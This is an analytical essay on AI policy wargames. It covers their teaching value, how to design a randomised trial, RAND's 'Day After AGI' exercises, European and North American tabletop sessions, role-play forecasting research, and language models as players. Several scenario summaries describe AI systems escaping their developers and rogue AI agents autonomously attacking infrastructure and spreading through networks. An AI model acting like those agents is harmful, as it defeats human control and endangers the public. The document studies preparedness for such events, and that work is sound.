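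Both meta-analyses found that games worked better alongside other teaching than on their own. Wouters and colleagues also found larger effects when people played over several sessions and in groups. By these standards, the Convergence Fellowship's plan to combine classes with several exercises is sensible, while a single afternoon's game with no classes is among the least promising ways to use wargames.

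Studies of role-play in international relations courses involve fewer people but resemble AI wargames more closely. In a 2006 study, Krain and Lantis compared students who took part in a simulated summit on global problems with students taught by more traditional methods, and found that both groups learned. In 2010, Chad Raymond compared international relations classes with and without a role-playing simulation, and found no significant difference in exam scores or teaching evaluations. Exams may miss what simulations teach best, since few exams test negotiation. But if simulations improve students' understanding of international politics as much as supporters claim, exam scores should reflect some of that improvement.

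Emergency planners use exercises that look even more like AI wargames. Hospital managers might sit around a table and work through a flood or a terrorist attack while an organiser introduces new problems. A 2017 review by Skryabina and colleagues found that participants often reported knowing more and feeling better prepared, and that the exercises exposed gaps in their organisations' plans. There was much less evidence about how the same people performed in later emergencies, which is what matters to patients. This is difficult to study because disasters are rare and, when one happens, it is hard to know how staff would have performed without the exercise.

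### How far these results carry over

The results of Sitzmann and of Wouters and colleagues come largely from topics with right answers. A computer simulation of a machine can consistently correct a trainee who uses the wrong procedure, because its designers know how the machine works. The facilitator of an AI wargame often has to guess how AI would behave. For this reason alone, the effect of 0.3 probably overstates how much AI wargames teach about AI, though it might be about right for what they teach about negotiating.

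Emergency exercises also have right answers. A nurse who doesn't know which entrance the ambulances will use can find out, and the hospital can check a month later that she remembers. She will also work with the same colleagues in a real emergency, so the group can practise together. Fellows leave for different jobs after a few months, so they keep only what they learned as individuals.

Students of international relations are probably the best guide to what fellows would learn, because they are close in age to many AI fellows and study similar problems. Fellows have usually competed for their places, so they may prepare harder and get more from a game than students who need the credit. But they may also get more from a seminar for the same reason, so a trial comparing the two would not necessarily show a larger benefit from games for fellows.

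The Convergence Fellowship recruits mid-career officials, who are harder to compare with the participants in these studies. They may learn more about AI and less about negotiation, since they have negotiated for years.

### What a proper trial would need

A fair study would compare the game with a written scenario followed by a discussion. Comparing it with nothing could show only that four hours of thinking about AI policy is better than none. Organisers would have to assign fellows at random, since those who choose a game over a seminar may differ from those who don't.

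Too few studies in this field use random assignment, although it isn't difficult. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot experiment with 42 people from a chat channel linked to LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a common topic. About half of them, chosen at random, considered a US–China crisis before estimating the chances of cooperation between the two countries. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

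A trial needs about 175 people who play a wargame and 175 who don't to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. The formula for the size of each group is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

This assumes that each person's result is independent, which is false in a wargame. Twelve people who watch the same treaty collapse tend to learn the same thing from it. The intra-group correlation measures this effect as the share of the variation in scores that comes from which group a person was in. If it is 0.1 and each game has 12 players, the trial needs 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.1 times as many people. That is about 366 people in each arm, or 31 games and 31 seminars of 12 people each.

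Nobody has measured this correlation for AI wargames. The table shows how much depends on it.

| Intra-group correlation | Games needed to detect an effect of 0.3 | Games needed to detect an effect of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 23 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 31 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 47 | 17 |

The correlation could easily be high, because the facilitator's rulings affect everyone in the room. Putting more people in each game would therefore help only a little. Running more games with different facilitators would help more, and would also show whether people learn from the game itself or just from one good facilitator.

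A fellowship with 24 places could run one game and one seminar, with 12 people in each. Even if the organisers knew the correlation within groups in advance, they could reliably detect only an effect of about 1.7 standard deviations, enough to place the average player above 95% of the seminar group. Hardly any teaching method has an effect that large. A fellowship that finds no difference between its two groups has therefore learned almost nothing, and any large difference it finds is probably due to chance differences between the groups.

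The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising ran 43 games in just under four years. At that rate, 31 games would take nearly three years, which is feasible, but the organisers would also need to control who played. Most of the 43 groups already existed and had arranged a game for their own members, and a company that has paid for a wargame won't want half of its staff sent to a seminar instead.

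Organisers who choose their players carefully would have the same objection. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a game adapted from the AI Futures exercise, whose organisers invited people who might influence the direction of the animal movement and gave them roles that matched their expertise. That makes sense if the aim is to change a movement's plans, but without random assignment, nobody could separate the effect of the game from existing differences between the people invited and everyone else.

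A fellowship could avoid turning anyone away by giving every fellow both the game and the seminar. Half would play first, half would hold the seminar first, and all of them would take the test in between. Researchers already randomise whole teams in wargames for other purposes. To study players' decisions in a US–China crisis, *Human vs. Machine* (2024) randomly assigned each team an AI weapon with high or low accuracy and a crew with high or low training. The same procedure would work for a study of learning.

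The drawback is that fellows who do both can't be compared months later, when transfer would appear. A later comparison would require some fellows to miss the game until the study was over. They could then play it at a reunion, but by then many would have jobs and some wouldn't come.

Testing participants before the trial as well as after it would reduce the number of games needed from 31 to about 24, if scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.7. The saving is no larger because the first test can't predict which groups will get a strange ruling. If a quarter of participants missed the final test, a trial without the first test would need 35 games instead of 31.

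Whoever marks the tests shouldn't know which fellows played. The task should be new to both groups, such as drafting an agreement on AI chips when the game dealt with safety research, so that players can't simply repeat what happened in the game. The test should also include false claims that a game might have taught, and fellows should rate how likely each is to be true. Otherwise a game would look like a clear success if it made people better at drafting treaties but also convinced them that every treaty fails.

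No single fellowship can do this, but several could share the work. If each cohort had 24 fellows and supplied one game and one seminar, 24 cohorts would be enough for the version with two tests. Six programmes running two cohorts a year each could finish in two years. The games would take facilitators about 96 hours in total, which is small compared with the hundreds of hours fellows already spend playing them. The hard part would be getting six programmes to agree on one test.

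## What research and policy games have produced

Even a game that teaches its players little can produce something useful to others, such as a list of questions a government should answer before a crisis. RAND has published the largest body of such work on AI, in a series of reports that began in October 2025. Other organisations have run one-off exercises for officials, researchers and campaigners.

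### What a game can contribute to research

In her 2020 doctoral dissertation, Elizabeth Bartels, a wargame researcher at RAND, sorted policy games into four types according to what the researcher wants to learn. System exploration games suit poorly understood problems. Players from different fields show which parts of the problem they think matter and how those parts connect. In an alternative conditions game, the researcher changes one circumstance of a problem and compares the players' decisions. In an innovation game, players try to invent new options, and in an evaluation game they test an existing one.

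Suppose the subject is an AI model that has escaped from the company that built it. An exploratory game might reveal that officials from five agencies each expect a different agency to take charge. A researcher could study alternative conditions by giving half the groups a reliable estimate of what the model can do and leaving the other half to guess. In an innovation game, players would propose new ways to contain the model. In an evaluation game, players would receive a draft containment plan, and an opposing team would try to defeat it.

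These purposes need different amounts of evidence. An innovation game succeeds if one player has one good idea, even if no other group would think of it. A researcher studying alternative conditions needs at least two comparable games, and usually far more, because having different players can be enough to make two groups decide differently.

The published AI games are mostly exploratory. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), for example, describes a game about how AGI might change relations between states whose leaders also face economic, military and cultural problems.

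### RAND's Day After exercises

In a "Day After AGI" exercise, 10 to 16 people spend two hours discussing an AI crisis. They usually act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in emergencies, with the facilitator as national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss options that their fictional staffs have prepared and decide what to recommend. The expert then tells them how the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again.

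Players don't have to prepare, so RAND can run the exercise often. Rich Girven, one of the researchers behind it, counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 hours of play, or about 13 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, a web page about the series, now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

RAND writes the second turn in advance, so players get the same news whatever they recommended in the first. This is hardly a wargame by NATO's definition, which requires players to face the consequences of their choices. The fixed script lets analysts compare groups, because every group responds to the same events, but it can't show what any recommendation would have led to.

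**Robot Insurgency.** RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories.

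In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt any Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. Because it would be hard for the United States to mobilise against China while asking for its help, players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

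RAND's analysts concluded that the United States needs the ability to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, more resilient infrastructure, and a response plan written before a crisis. The demand to know who was responsible is unsurprising, since the designers withheld the culprit's identity and asked players to consider it. The conflict between the possible responses is more informative, because it suggests that a government that misidentifies the culprit could provoke the country whose help it needs.

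The report lists seven capabilities and five "playbooks", or prepared plans, that players wanted. The players had no budget, so they could ask for backup food, health and finance systems, secure communications and a way to counterattack a rogue AI without giving anything up. A government reading the list can't tell which they would have paid for first. Players of Intelligence Rising have to choose because they are limited to two actions, although that limit is artificial.

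According to the report, 50 people took part, including 17 current or former US officials. Eleven of those officials were in the fourth session, while nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts. Because the groups differed so much, a point all four raised probably didn't depend on one kind of expertise, though the shared briefing may have prompted it. Policy analysts may also be especially likely to conclude that the government needs more analysis.

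The crisis in the Two Moonshots scenario is about competition. US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the scenario.

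Players debated whether to believe either claim and what was holding American companies back. They often suggested more investment and looser energy rules, and some options involved giving the companies classified data. The paper concludes that the government needs to understand the most advanced AI well enough to judge such claims, and needs a framework for working with the companies that build it.

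Players who worried more about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. A different group of players could therefore have given different advice. The game was more useful for showing where players disagreed. Much of the disagreement was about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, which researchers can study without a game.

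RAND ran six sessions of the Cyber Surprise scenario in 2025, according to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter post about the resulting report. In the scenario, China has built LING MAO, an AI system that repairs weaknesses in software so quickly that American spies are losing their access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit US factories, banks and telecommunications, and disrupt Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to Beijing but doesn't prove its involvement.

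Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use their remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested trying to acquire the model. They also complained that they knew too little about what either country's AI could do. The post calls their willingness to escalate "striking". But everyone played an American official, so nobody had to decide how China would retaliate. The scenario also gave players a shrinking advantage, which is a strong reason to act early. RAND could test how much of the aggression came from this by running a version in which American access stayed stable.

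RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) combines results from 26 games of two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society", played between April 2025 and May 2026. The players included former officials, business and civil-society leaders, and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put people out of work faster than retraining and unemployment programmes could respond. They expected income tax revenue to fall just as governments needed to spend more, and feared that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight.

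RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and approving emergency spending in advance, to begin once job losses pass a set level. The players' agreement is evidence that informed people have little confidence in existing safety nets. Because the games began with AI disrupting the economy, their agreement isn't evidence that mass unemployment is likely. An economist could test the tax argument more directly by calculating how much revenue a country would lose if, say, a tenth of its wages became company profits.

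The series also covers biological weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Early warning would also help in a natural pandemic.

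### A government's leverage disappears

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's European arm ran them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers.

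The ministers' country had publicly backed and funded the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were now using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, the ministers had some influence over the developer, but using it meant admitting that they had backed a dangerous product. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, with few safeguards. Making FlowGPT safer would no longer stop the criminals, because they could switch to the new model.

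The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They also could not reliably assess FlowGPT themselves, so they had to depend on what its developer told them. Shamir and colleagues report that players wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, independent experts who could evaluate models, and a baseline review of how exposed the country's infrastructure was.

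The report also suggests using public funding and government contracts to get more information from developers. This could work with FlowGPT's developer, but it gives a government no leverage over a competitor that it doesn't fund and that has already released its model. The second turn is valuable because it shows this weakness in an otherwise sensible policy.

These sessions come closer than most to testing the people who would handle a real crisis, though officials who advise ministers may not decide as ministers would. The change between turns is also similar to testing players under different conditions. But the open-weight model always appeared after players had spent a turn discussing the problem, so some of the change in their thinking could have come from having more time.

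### Ottawa, Washington and Warsaw

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a day. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*, participants considered five possible states of AI in 2030. These ranged from the mildest, in which AI had barely improved, to the worst, in which nobody could control a superintelligence.

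The workshop summary concludes that governments must prepare for the full range of possible futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. But the organisers had chosen the five futures beforehand to illustrate neglected risks and had sent participants a paper about them, so this conclusion is close to the workshop's premise. The recommendations go further and include preventing anyone from building such systems until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. Readers can't tell how many of the officials supported that recommendation, because the summary also draws on published literature and doesn't necessarily reflect every participant's view. The summary describes its findings as preliminary.

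The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation the think tank ran in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium. Players represented bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They received ambiguous reports that an AI company might have lost control of a system, followed by signs of foreign interference and of a possible Chinese AGI. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for these events. Researchers could check this claim, since Huang may not know about every plan, especially if some are classified.

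In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play the game adapted from the AI Futures exercise. For three hours, they played governments, AI companies, meat producers, campaigners, funders and the media. The story began in January 2029, when the Chinese introduced an AI system for raising caged chickens in China and parts of Africa.

In the first round, the US team banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. Campaigns against the Chinese system in Africa achieved little because the chicken was cheap and plentiful. Vegan employees of an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike briefly got results, but then AGI made the employees replaceable and the government ordered the company to fire them. By the end of the game, the United States and China were close to a world war.

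The organisers concluded that public campaigns might be too slow during rapid AI progress, and that animal groups should build relationships with AI companies and prepare for sudden donations from their newly rich employees. At least one player came away thinking that the movement had little time left to influence the future. The organisers warned that the game was not a prediction. They also wanted a future version to focus more on animals, because much of the play had been about the AI race.

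One participant found it striking that an earlier version had also ended with the United States and China escalating. But both versions came from an exercise about a race between those two countries, so the second ending adds little support to the first. One player made the more useful suggestion that animal groups write their strategies first and then test them in a game. In Bartels's terms, this would replace an exploratory game with an evaluation.

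### What happened to the results

The clearest documented uses are in further research. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) used observations from five RAND exercises, along with interviews and existing literature, to identify what businesses and civil society could do about AI risks. They suggest, for instance, that insurers, investors and large customers could reward companies for meeting safety standards. However, Predd and Girven also work on the games, so RAND was using its own results, and readers can't separate the games' contribution from that of the interviews.

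AI 2027 reports that about 25 tabletop exercises informed its scenario. The exercises therefore directly influenced a widely read piece of research, although this doesn't show which events in the scenario came from players. The AI Futures exercise now starts from that scenario. If later groups race in much the way it describes, their behaviour doesn't independently confirm it, because earlier players helped to shape the scenario that later players are given.

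The Institute for Security and Technology said its simulation would inform its next phase of research on human oversight of AI, but this was a statement of intent. The Warsaw organisers published their materials so that others could run the game. This makes further games easier, but it is not evidence that any group has changed its strategy.

Effects on government are harder to establish. Smith and colleagues set out what the United States might build, but don't name an agency that has adopted any of it. The Ottawa workshop was better placed to influence policy because part of the Canadian government co-hosted it, and the European sessions presented recommendations directly to senior officials. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which members of two US House committees played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations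 played the Chinese government. Those legislators can write laws and question agencies, but their attendance alone doesn't show that the game led them to do either.

A convincing case would need more specific evidence, such as a revised emergency plan that cites an exercise, or a budget request for equipment that officials first requested during one. Even then, the officials might have wanted the revision or the equipment before they played. Organisers could learn more by asking players before the exercise what they planned to change, then asking six months later what they had changed and whether they could share the documents. This would miss secret plans, but it would be much better evidence than a participant's enthusiasm on the day.

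### What a few runs can show

The main objection to drawing conclusions from these games is statistical. If one group goes to war, that shows war can happen under those rules, but it is almost no evidence of how often groups would go to war. Even if four groups out of four do so, the true rate could still be as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level, assuming the groups are independent. That rate is also only for groups playing the game, and the chance of war in reality could be very different.

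Defenders reply that the games aren't meant to estimate chances. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues cite the policy scholar Edward Parson, whose work also influenced Intelligence Rising, for the view that games help when researchers don't yet know which factors matter. The economist Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games during the Cold War, observed that even an imaginative person can't list the things that would never occur to them. Other players can suggest those things, so even a game run only once can be worthwhile for this purpose.

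This defence works for exploration and innovation, but organisers often make claims it doesn't cover. Girven also writes that the sessions reveal how decision quality changes as technology accelerates. To show that, RAND would need to give comparable groups the same problem at different speeds and score their decisions. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven sessions in which China exploits American anger about AI. It says players "found" that hostile propaganda succeeds because people already distrust the government and AI companies, rather than because it is convincing. But the players were acting as policymakers, and the games didn't test the propaganda on members of the public. The players may be right, but their claim is an opinion that needs testing with surveys or experiments.

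Repeating a scenario gives rare ideas more chances to appear and shows which reactions are common. The table shows the chance that at least one group raises a point that only a quarter of groups would think of. It also shows the lowest true rate of a reaction that is compatible, at the 95% level, with every group reacting that way.

| Runs of one scenario | Chance of hearing the rarer point | Lowest rate if every group reacts alike |
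|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5% |
| 4, as in Robot Insurgency | 68% | 47% |
| 6, as in Two Moonshots | 82% | 61% |
| 10, as in Viral Uplift | 94% | 74% |

In RAND's Robot Insurgency, all four groups wanted to coordinate with companies, allies and the public to fight the rogue AI. Only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks they needed to do this. If RAND had stopped after a single session, it would quite likely have published a coordination plan that overlooked this problem.

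More runs also make analysis harder. For its 26 economic games, RAND had notetakers fill in a standard template, used an internal AI tool to combine the notes, and reviewed the results. This is a practical way to find common themes, but a summary focused on what most groups raised could easily omit the remark about the telephones, which was valuable because the other groups had missed it. Analysts therefore need to search for unusual points separately.

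A report's total number of games can also overstate how often each scenario was repeated. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* also draws on 26 games, but these average only about five per scenario. The economic report also covers one of the five scenarios, Business and Civil Society, over an overlapping period. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* adds 17 games from Europe or with European scenarios, some of which may appear in the other reports. Adding up the totals could therefore count the same session two or three times.

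Even runs of the same scenario may not be identical. Smith and colleagues made small changes to Robot Insurgency between sessions to sharpen the discussion. Such changes are sensible while designers are still exploring a problem, but they make it harder to tell why two groups differed.

The researchers now plan to give some future groups a tool that identifies the attacker, or better-protected infrastructure, to see whether this helps. The exercise would then compare different conditions, so the number of runs would matter much more. Suppose four groups play with the tool and four without, and the researchers record whether each group recommends mobilising against China. The difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if all four groups on one side did so and none on the other did. A split of four to one could easily be chance. The researchers' plan to wait for many more runs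 before judging which policies are best therefore seems right.

### What fellows can take into their own research

A game is more likely to give a fellow a good research question than a finding. In Robot Insurgency, players didn't know whether the government could shut down particular robots or infrastructure, or how it would coordinate with the companies that own them. A fellow could spend the following weeks finding out which laws allow an agency to disconnect a private data centre, who would sign the order and how long it would take. The answer would be useful even if the game's rogue AI were completely unrealistic.

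Fellows who help run a game can make its results easier for others to use. RAND's notetakers recorded both what players asked for and what the analysts thought the discussion implied. Fellows could keep these in separate columns and note which ideas players raised before the briefing or the facilitator mentioned them. They could also ask each player to write down a recommendation privately before the discussion begins, because after an hour of talking it is hard to tell whether players agree or are deferring to the most senior person in the room.

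It also helps to decide the game's purpose in advance. If the fellow wants new ideas, it makes sense to invite people from very different backgrounds and change the scenario whenever it becomes dull. If they want to know whether better information makes players less aggressive, they should vary only the information, assign groups at random and treat two sessions as only a pilot. The write-up should include the full briefing and every inject, so that a sceptical reader can see what the players were told before reaching their conclusions.

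## Do players decide as real decision-makers would?

Fellows learn something about the US and Chinese governments from a wargame only if the players behave roughly as those governments would. Researchers can test this by having people role-play a real dispute that they don't recognise and comparing their decisions with what happened. Nobody seems to have done this for disputes about AI, but Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School did it for disputes about pay, takeovers and water.

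### Role-playing disguised conflicts

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compares three ways of predicting how a conflict will end. All participants received the same description of a real conflict, usually with the names changed, and the same short list of possible outcomes. The unaided judges, mostly students, picked the outcome they thought most likely. So did 21 game theorists, who use mathematics to study how people should act when their results depend on what others do. The game theorists could take as long as they liked and use any theory they thought would help.

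The role-players were also mostly students. Each read a description of one role, met the other parties and improvised until the group reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour. The group's decision counted as its forecast. Across six conflicts, 64% of the role-plays ended as the real conflict had. The game theorists were right 37% of the time and the unaided judges 28%, compared with 27% for picking from the list at random.

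Three years later, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts and dropped one in which the opposing parties never met. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight conflicts.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
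| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company resists a takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel executives consider building new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria argue over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
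| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-players did better than game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 times. Repeating a role-play also helped. The groups' most common outcome matched the real one in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer matched it in three.

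The case most like an AI race is the dispute between Iraq and Syria, two military governments moving troops towards their shared border. Nine of the ten role-play groups predicted the outcome correctly, but so did six of the eight game theorists, and a gap that small could easily be chance. The evidence that role-play predicts conflicts between states comes from this one conflict and ten groups of students.

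*Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009) reports the most useful result for fellowships. Participants predicted decisions in nine conflicts by imagining themselves in each party's position, without acting out the roles. Students were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduates 31%, barely better than chance at 28%. When groups acted out the roles, accuracy was 60%. A seminar leader who asks fellows what Beijing would do is asking for role thinking, and on this evidence their answers will be little better than guesses. Acting out the roles seems to help because participants face someone who refuses, bargains or loses patience.

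The method of structured analogies takes less effort and falls somewhere in between in accuracy. People list past conflicts that resemble the current one, rate how similar they are, and base the forecast on how those conflicts ended. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasters who used this method were right 45% of the time. Fellows could use it in an afternoon with arms control treaties, though they would have trouble finding a past case that resembles a superintelligence.

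### Objections to the experiments

Several critics suspected that Green had chosen conflicts unsuitable for game theory. In response, he looked up which kinds of conflict game theorists had tried to forecast, such as civil unrest and the sharing of a common resource, and chose three new cases of those kinds. The game theorists' forecasts were more accurate on these, at 39%, but the role-players' reached 63%.

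The sample of game theorists was also small, since only 21 of the 558 people Green contacted took part. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) argues that a survey of expert opinion needs only five to 20 experts, and that volunteers are probably keener than students in a class. Game theorists who had more experience or spent more time didn't forecast noticeably better. A better objection, which Green concedes, is that there is no evidence that the game theorists built formal models. The experiments therefore tested their judgement more than game theory, but that matters little to someone deciding whether to trust a role-play.

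For that person, a more serious worry is that the descriptions hinted at the outcome. Armstrong and Green wrote most of them after the conflicts had ended, and could have stressed whatever turned out to matter. But the unaided judges read the same descriptions and did little better than chance. It's possible, but less likely, that hints helped only the people acting out the conflict. Reading the role descriptions doesn't seem to have been enough to improve forecasts, because an earlier experiment by Armstrong and a colleague found that judges who were shown them did no better.

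Scoring each forecast as right or wrong is also crude, since a forecast of a medium-length strike is quite useful to someone facing a long one. Green had five people rate how useful each possible forecast would have been, from 0 to 10. Forecasts from role-plays averaged 6.6, those from game theorists 4.3, and random picks 4.1.

Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, told his commentators that none of their concerns threatened his preference for role-play. He may be right, but the method's defenders are mostly the people who developed it. About three-quarters of the role-plays in the 2002 study came from Armstrong's earlier work. Armstrong also says he expected reviewers to reject the study, so he told Green in advance that the journal would accept it if Green answered the reviewers' substantive concerns reasonably. This doesn't make the results wrong, and Green's own role-plays had similar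 results to Armstrong's. But eight conflicts studied by two close collaborators are weak evidence for a general claim, and a team with no stake in the method should repeat the work.

### From a pay dispute to an AI race

Green's results count against a common doubt that newcomers can't play powerful people realistically in training games. His role-players were mostly students, and choosing them more carefully didn't obviously help. In the steel case, he gave the chairman's role to "natural leaders" in eight of the groups, and five of those eight were right, compared with five of the other nine. In the nurses' dispute, students usually settled within an hour, while two groups of experienced managers, negotiators and mediators talked for an hour and a half without agreeing, although both then correctly named the real settlement as the likely result.

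But most people have some idea of how an argument about pay goes, while few know how the Politburo would discuss a stolen AI model, so a newcomer's instincts may be much less useful in an AI game. The students also received facts about each party's situation, taken from news reports or from the people involved, whereas designers of AI games have to invent most of theirs.

Players in AI games also make many decisions in a row. If a role-play has a 62% chance of matching reality on each decision, and the decisions are independent, it has only a 15% chance of matching reality on all four of four decisions. In practice, one early mistake may put players in a situation that the real parties would never have reached. This is a good reason not to treat a single game as a forecast. Patterns across many games deserve more trust, as Green's repeated role-plays did, but his groups didn't all depend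 on the same three facilitators to tell them what their actions had caused.

The conflict that Green dropped in 2005 is the one most like the final decision in Intelligence Rising. Upjohn, an American drug company, had to decide what to do about Panalba, a drug with serious side effects, and fought to keep selling it. Of 83 groups that played Upjohn's board, 76% made the same choice, which only 34% of unaided judges had expected. Game theorists did slightly better than the role-players, with 84% correct. Armstrong had argued for leaving the case out because nobody played the consumers, so there was no negotiation to simulate. That's reasonable, but leaving it out also lowers the game theorists' average in the 2002 study from 37% to 28%.

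Panalba gives some support to the finding that no team in Intelligence Rising delayed the most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns. People playing a company's board may take risks with other people's safety that outsiders don't expect, and real boards may do the same. But the case involves only one company, and Armstrong made up some details to emphasize how extreme it was. The players also risked strangers' health, whereas a company deploying an unsafe AI in the game endangers everyone, including itself.

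Professionals may dismiss an accurate game because it surprises them. In the late 1990s, executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, played the managers of competing generators before the government split up the market. Their behavior in the game differed so much from what they thought the companies would and should do that they ignored the result. A manager later told Green that the exercise had foretold the future, "as we were to find out to our cost". One case proves little, since nobody collects examples of role-plays that people were right to ignore. But it suggests asking players in the debrief whether they did anything they would have predicted the real party wouldn't do.

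### Changing one thing at a time

Some researchers use wargames to find out what makes players decide differently. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022), by Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider, explains how scholars can do this by treating games as a source of data and paying attention to who plays and how the designers vary the scenario. In a separate study, Lin-Greenberg had groups of national security professionals respond to the loss of an aircraft. Those that lost a drone retaliated less than those that lost a crewed plane.

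A larger example is *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, which draws on a crisis game with 580 players. Some teams learned that their nuclear command systems might be vulnerable to hacking, and others learned that they could hack their opponent's. Fear about their own systems didn't push teams into immediate nuclear use. Confidence that they could disable the other side's weapons was more dangerous because it encouraged more aggressive attacks.

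Getting enough groups is the main difficulty. Andrew Reddie and colleagues proposed a solution in *Next-generation wargames* (2018). They put a three-player game called SIGNAL online so that many people could play under the same rules, with low-yield nuclear weapons available in only some games. This produces far more games than in-person play, but most online players have no experience advising a president.

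Whether that matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Pauly studied records of American political and military games from the Cold War and found that officials and strategists were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Opinion surveys have found ordinary Americans much more willing. The public would therefore be a poor guide to how often leaders would use such weapons, but may still be a fair guide to what makes their use more or less likely. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer combined 162 comparisons from experiments on both elites and the public, and concluded that scholars had exaggerated how differently the two groups make decisions.

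An AI game with fellows as players is therefore better for comparing the effects of different rules than for estimating how often governments would cheat. If half the teams can inspect each other's data centres and those teams keep their treaties more often, inspections may help real governments as well. The percentage of teams that cheat is much weaker evidence of the percentage of governments that would. Even the comparison could mislead if the facilitator, who knows which teams have inspectors, unconsciously favours them.

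### Language models as players

Language models could serve as both players and facilitators at almost no cost. Using them in training raises the same question of whether players decide as real decision-makers would, but here a player may be software imitating what people have written about governments.

In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, built Snow Globe, an open-source system for running wargames with language models. As Hogan and Brennen (2024) describe in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, each model player receives a description of its character and the story so far, then writes what it would do. Another model, acting as facilitator, combines the plans into an account of what happens next. The designers found that the game world became less predictable when they added "Include unexpected consequences" to the facilitator's instructions.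 People can take any of the roles, including the facilitator's.

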